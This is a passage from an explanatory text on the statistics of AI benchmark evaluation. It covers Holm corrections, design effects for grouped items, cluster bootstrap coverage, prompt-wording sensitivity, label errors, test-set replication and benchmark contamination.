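Nine models make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce 1.8 significant differences on average. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match it.

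Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied the correction to published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.065, though each would have been significant if tested alone, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so could not pair the models' answers question by question. If Wang's rule holds for these models, pairing would shrink the standard errors by about 30%, and all three gaps would be significant after the correction.

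Researchers disagree about whether to widen intervals for the same reason. Bestgen sees no need, because an interval estimates the size of a difference and is not a test. Arawjo's software widens all pairwise intervals so that they hold simultaneously. The choice depends on how people use the intervals. An ordinary interval is fine for a single planned comparison, but scanning dozens of intervals for those that exclude zero amounts to running dozens of tests. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* reports five results with p < 0.05 among 72 tests, when chance alone would produce three or four. In the judge study, the gain on mathematics was the best of five categories, and multiplying its unpaired p-value by five to account for this gives a value between 0.06 and 0.07.

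Another option is to score every model on the same resamples and count how often each ranks first. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) did this for five models, resampling whole tasks. TGTree came first in 52% of resamples and Pause-2 in 42%, so TGTree's lead was slight. Leaving out one task, BoolQ, changed TGTree's share to 27% and Pause-2's to 67%.

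## What the interval leaves out: grouped items, wording, labels and new data

A bootstrap interval covers only the variation that the resampling imitates. Resampling GPT-5.2's 639 marks on the medical questions imitates drawing new questions from the same source, while the prompt, reference answers and marking stay the same. If a different prompt would have raised the accuracy by five points, or if a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, the interval would be just as wide.

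### Several questions on one passage

The ordinary bootstrap resamples questions as if they were independent, but many benchmarks collect them in groups. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of them wrong. Five questions on one passage therefore carry less information than five questions on five passages, and the ordinary interval is too narrow.

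In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish described this loss as a design effect, which is the variance of a score under the grouped design divided by its variance if all items were independent. It depends on m, the number of items per group, and on the intra-class correlation ρ, the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences between groups. The formula takes three steps:

1. Let v be the variance of a single mark. If the m marks on one passage were independent, their sum would have variance mv.
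2. Marks on the same passage have correlation ρ, so each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρv. The variance of the sum is mv + m(m − 1)ρv.
3. Dividing by mv gives the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1).

The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same standard error.

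Miller measured the effect for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, standard errors that allow for grouping were 1.10 times as large as ordinary ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages, and 3.05 on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage. Solving the formula for ρ gives roughly 0.09 for RACE-H, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.54 for DROP.

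Take a test of 2,000 questions on 400 passages, five to a passage, and a model that gets 75% right. The table shows what happens at those values of ρ and at the two extremes:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Correct half-width | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.9 points | 95% |
| 0.09 (as on RACE-H) | 1.36 | 1,471 | ±2.2 points | 91% |
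| 0.28 (as on MGSM) | 2.12 | 943 | ±2.8 points | 82% |
| 0.54 (as on DROP) | 3.16 | 633 | ±3.4 points | 73% |
| 1 | 5 | 400 | ±4.2 points | 62% |

In the last row, the model gets either all or none of a passage's questions right, so the 2,000 questions are worth only 400.

Adding questions about new passages increases the effective sample size more than adding questions about existing ones. At ρ = 0.28, writing five extra questions for each of the 400 passages raises it from 943 to 1,136. Writing 2,000 questions about 400 new passages instead raises it to 1,887.

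Researchers who have the individual marks can use Miller's formula, which does not require an estimate of ρ. For every ordered pair of questions on the same passage, it multiplies the two marks' deviations from the average. It then sums these products, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. The formula needs a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals still fell short of their intended coverage on small benchmarks.

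### Resampling whole groups

The cluster bootstrap makes the same correction by resampling. For the reading test, the computer draws 400 passages with replacement, takes all five marks for each passage drawn, and computes the score. The hierarchical bootstrap adds a second draw, taking five questions with replacement from each passage drawn. Both methods work for F1, because the computer can add up the confusion-matrix counts of the items it draws.

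Anglin tested both on a simulated population of 2,000 people who had each written 60 texts. The classifier's chance of labelling a text correctly varied from person to person, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes ρ about 0.11. Each test contained texts from 5 to 50 people. With about three texts per person, intervals from a bootstrap that ignored the grouping contained the true value about 92% of the time. With about 30 texts per person, an ordinary formula-based interval contained it about 65% of the time. The design effect is 1.22 for three texts per person and 4.2 for 30, which implies coverage of 92% and 66%, almost exactly the simulated results.

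Both kinds of group resampling helped, but neither was best in every case. With 20 people and about 30 texts per person, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. Anglin stabilised both methods by adding an invented person with one success and one failure. With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were wider than necessary.

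The hierarchical bootstrap counts some of the noise twice. The differences between people's observed averages already include the chance variation in which texts each person contributed, and resampling the texts adds that variation again. At ρ = 0.11 this widens the interval by about 10% with 30 texts per person and by about 22% with three. With only 20 people, the cluster bootstrap's interval is somewhat too narrow, so the extra 10% happens to bring the coverage close to 95%.

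Anglin also calculated how grouping affects the interval's width for a sample of 400 labeled texts. At a recall of 0.90 and ρ = 0.1, the half-width is 4.3 points if the texts come from 40 people and 9.3 points if they come from eight.

Tests of AI agents have more levels of grouping. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced DigiWorld, which tests whether agents can operate 15 Android apps through the screen. Each app has scenarios, such as sending money to a contact, and each scenario has many configurations, with different amounts, stored data, colour themes and starting screens. An agent may also attempt the same configuration several times, because its actions vary from run to run.

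To measure coverage, D'Oro and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs of each. They based the amount of variation at each level on the results of real models. The coverage of 95% intervals for the overall score depended on what the bootstrap resampled:

| Levels resampled | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
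| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Each simulated evaluation has 9,720 runs but only 120 scenarios, whose success rates vary within an app with a standard deviation of about 25 points. That variation alone gives an average success rate of 41% a standard error of 25/√120 = 2.3 points, compared with 0.5 points if the runs were independent. Repeated runs add little information, since in the real results, with three runs per configuration, agents failed every run on about 68% of configurations and succeeded in every run on about 32%.

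Resampling every level can also make intervals too wide. In another of their simulations, the standard deviation across scenarios was only 8 points. Intervals from resampling runs alone contained the true score 60% of the time, while those from the full hierarchy always contained it but were five times as wide.

D'Oro and colleagues don't resample the apps, because they chose the 15 themselves and define the overall score as the average over exactly those apps. That is reasonable, but the interval then doesn't account for how an agent would do on an app outside those 15. In general, the right unit to resample is the one the researchers sampled. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts directly from the population, instead of choosing people first, ordinary intervals reached about 95% coverage even though some texts shared an author.

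### Prompt wording

The prompt audit *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. It used the same 500 items from each benchmark with five versions of the prompt. Most versions kept the instruction next to the text. One moved the instruction and the list of labels ahead of the text and asked for the answer at the end.

On two classification benchmarks, AG News (news topics) and SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews), this move lowered accuracy for all five of the main models. The table shows the largest and smallest drop on each benchmark:

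| Benchmark | Model | Instruction next to the text | Instruction moved | Drop, with 95% paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 27.6% | 47.1 points (42.2 to 51.9) |
| AG News | Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.2% | 66.0% | 23.2 points (19.2 to 27.5) |
| SST-2 | Mistral-7B | 88.4% | 43.4% | 45.0 points (40.5 to 49.7) |
| SST-2 | Phi-4-mini | 92.1% | 86.0% | 6.1 points (3.4 to 8.8) |

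An accuracy interval on 500 items has a half-width of at most 4.4 points. Two teams could therefore test the same model on the same AG News items, publish correct intervals, and still report accuracies that differ by ten times the half-width because they put the instruction in different places. The researchers suggest that a model may treat a single sentence without an adjacent instruction as text to continue, but they did not test this.

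Sensitivity to wording did not increase with difficulty. MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning, was the hardest of the five benchmarks, and the main models scored 16% to 29% on it. Across ten models, the median gap between the best and worst of four wordings was 11 points on MMLU-Pro and 46 points on AG News. Chance can produce a gap of about four points between the highest and lowest of four scores on 500 items, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence that wording matters. These models are small, and the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

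A bootstrap can include variation from wording if researchers run several prompts and resample the prompts as well as the items. Suppose accuracy varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the score from one wording is used to estimate the average over wordings, its standard error is at least 5 points, even on a million items. Averaging over five wordings reduces this minimum to 2.2 points. But five prompts are too few for a reliable bootstrap, and nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts to sample from. Publishing each exact prompt with its score is more informative than combining a few prompts into one interval.

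The same study also shows how a marking program can distort a score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, one prompt included an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The models' average accuracy was 14.2% with this prompt and 79.6% with the others. The marking program accepted an answer only if the response, or its last line, began with the correct letter. When the researchers searched the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is", the average rose to 75.5%. The interval for a score of 14.2% on 500 items has a half-width of only 3.1 points. Resampling could not have revealed the error, because every resample is drawn from the same faulty marks.

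### Wrong and disputed labels

The interval doesn't account for errors in the reference labels. Suppose that a two-class test has 2,000 items and that 5% of its labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A model that classifies 95% of the items correctly agrees with the labels on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them. The interval runs from 89.2% to 91.8%, which excludes the model's real accuracy. On a test of 200,000 items with the same label error rate, the interval would narrow to between 90.4% and 90.6% and still exclude 95%.

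Hard tasks are more prone to unreliable labels because people find the items hard too. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to find factual errors in 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, judging each answer section by section. Their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators assigned to a section all agreed that it contained an error in only six cases.

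Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors in the same sections. They sent the disputed sections to adjudicators, including those where GPT-5 disagreed with the annotators. Medical experts ruled on the sections from their own knowledge, and professional fact-checkers ruled on them with published evidence. This produced three sets of reference labels and three scores for the same GPT-5 judgments:

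| Reference labels | Sections | Precision | Recall | F1, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections where the annotators agreed | 1,339 | 2% | 83% | 4 (1 to 7) |
| With rulings by medical experts | 1,730 | 90% | 71% | 80 (76 to 83) |
| With rulings by fact-checkers | 1,688 | 90% | 80% | 85 (82 to 88) |

GPT-5's score is very low on the first set because it flagged many sections that the annotators had all passed as correct, but the adjudicators later confirmed most of the errors it found. An F1 based on six positive sections is unreliable in any case, yet its interval, from 1 to 7, looks precise. The intervals come from 10,000 resamples of whole answers. Resampling sections instead would have moved the endpoints by at most three points of recall, so grouping mattered far less here than the choice of labels.

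The adjudicated scores are also biased, because GPT-5's own findings helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. An error that only another detector would have found could never enter the reference labels. Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5 with the same prompt, and its typical precision and recall imply an F1 of about 74 against the medical experts' labels and 77 against the fact-checkers', both below the published intervals for the original run.

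Even the adjudicators often disagreed. Medical experts differed on 22 of the 114 sections that two of them judged, and fact-checkers differed on 66 of 203. Most of these sections had already been disputed, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. The problem also appears in MedExpert, an earlier set of medical answers annotated by experts. GPT-5 flagged errors in 65 sections that the original annotators had left unmarked, and new expert adjudicators confirmed 51 of them. The adjudicators used a broader definition of error than MedExpert did, which accounts for some of the difference.

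Flawed items may also be concentrated among those that models fail. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in real software and runs tests on the result. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 problems, so flawed tests could account for most of its failures. The ordinary interval of ±3.4 points does not account for flawed tests.

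Researchers can also misjudge what a test item requires. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeated an experiment in which adding an irrelevant clause to a mathematics problem seemed to confuse language models. Current models' accuracy fell by nearly as much as in the original study, and the intervals accounted for many problems sharing a template. But many of the added clauses turned out to be relevant. After auditors removed those items, the drops were no longer distinguishable from zero. The auditors disagreed about how many items to keep, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%, and with so few items left a modest drop would be hard to detect.

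### New test data

All of these cases kept the same test items. The broadest check on an interval is to collect a new test set in the same way and score the same models on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for two benchmarks that had guided image recognition for almost a decade. For ImageNet, which asks a model to name the object in a photograph, the researchers collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original. They chose images from about the same period and hired online workers to check the labels, as the original team had.

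The best model scored 82.9% on the original images, with an interval from 82.5% to 83.2%, and 72.2% on the new ones. The drop of 10.7 points is about 30 times the half-width of the original interval. Accuracy fell by about 10 to 14 points across the ImageNet models, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

- The sampling gap comes from the luck of which images ended up in the new set. With 10,000 images it is at most about one point.
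- The adaptivity gap arises when researchers tune models on the test set over the years, so that the models fit its particular images.
- The distribution gap is the difference between the two populations of images, which remains even if the collectors follow the same recipe.

An ordinary interval covers only the first of these. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the distribution gap because models with higher original scores fell less, whereas years of tuning should have made the newest models fall the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. When the researchers picked only the easiest images from their candidates, models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy.

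*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found a statistical cause for part of that gap. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the named object. A limited number of workers can only estimate this share. If unclear images are common among the candidates, an image that seven out of ten workers accept often has a true share below 70%. The new set can then be harder than the old one even though the measured frequencies match. Resampling the original images could not have revealed this bias.

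The ranking of the models barely changed. The best ImageNet model fell from first place to third, and the models ranked 21st, 30th and 64th kept their ranks. Two models can therefore stay in the same order even when a change of test set moves both scores by more than ten points.

A related problem is that current language models may have seen the test during training. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on new variants of benchmark problems that require the same computation with different inputs. This comes close to repeating the ImageNet experiment, but with altered problems instead of newly collected ones. Average accuracy clearly fell only on problems from AIME, the school mathematics competition, which are hard and have circulated widely. The drop was 7.1 points for the 2025 problems and twice as large for those from 2024, which models have had longer to encounter. A year's AIME has only 30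 problems, so the interval for one model that solves 80% of them is about ±14 points. The drops are clear despite this because they are averages over 16 models.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested base models, which are language models that have completed only the first stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. The zero-credit scores are probably too low, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, and the uncorrected scores are probably too high. A bootstrap of the marks cannot measure the uncertainty represented by the gap between them.

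D'Oro and colleagues showed that memorisation alone can match a strong agent's score on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks that always begin from the same state. They recorded the agent's successful actions and wrote a script that replays them without any input from the screen. The script completed 71.1% of the tasks, and the agent 70.6%. An ordinary interval for the script would be ±4.6 points, about the same as the agent's. On DigiWorld, where the data and the starting screen change, a script of the same kind completed 6.9% of tasks and the agent 45.7%.

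### Which omissions resampling can repair

If researchers recorded which passage, author or scenario each item came from, they can often correct the interval for grouping by resampling those groups, without collecting anything new. Measuring variation between runs and between prompts requires more model calls but no new items or labels.

If several people labelled each item, the bootstrap can draw one of their labels at random each time, which widens the interval to reflect their disagreement. The interval will still miss errors that the annotators share, such as the factual mistakes that every first reader in the medical study missed. Finding these errors requires new labels, preferably for a random sample of items rather than only those that models get wrong. If experts recheck 200 random labels and find ten wrong, the error rate is 5%, with a Wilson interval from 2.7% to 9.0%. That is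 precise enough to show whether label errors or sampling error is the larger problem.

When the test differs from the population of interest, researchers need new items. They also need new items when test items have leaked, unless they can identify and remove the leaked ones.

The width of the reported interval for a hard task is therefore usually a lower bound on the uncertainty. Hard benchmarks often have disputed labels and often base many questions on a small amount of expert material. But an interval can be too wide if the method is conservative, if the hierarchical bootstrap counts noise twice, or if the test includes most of the items anyone cares about. The AG News results also show that wording can matter more on an easy task than on a hard one.
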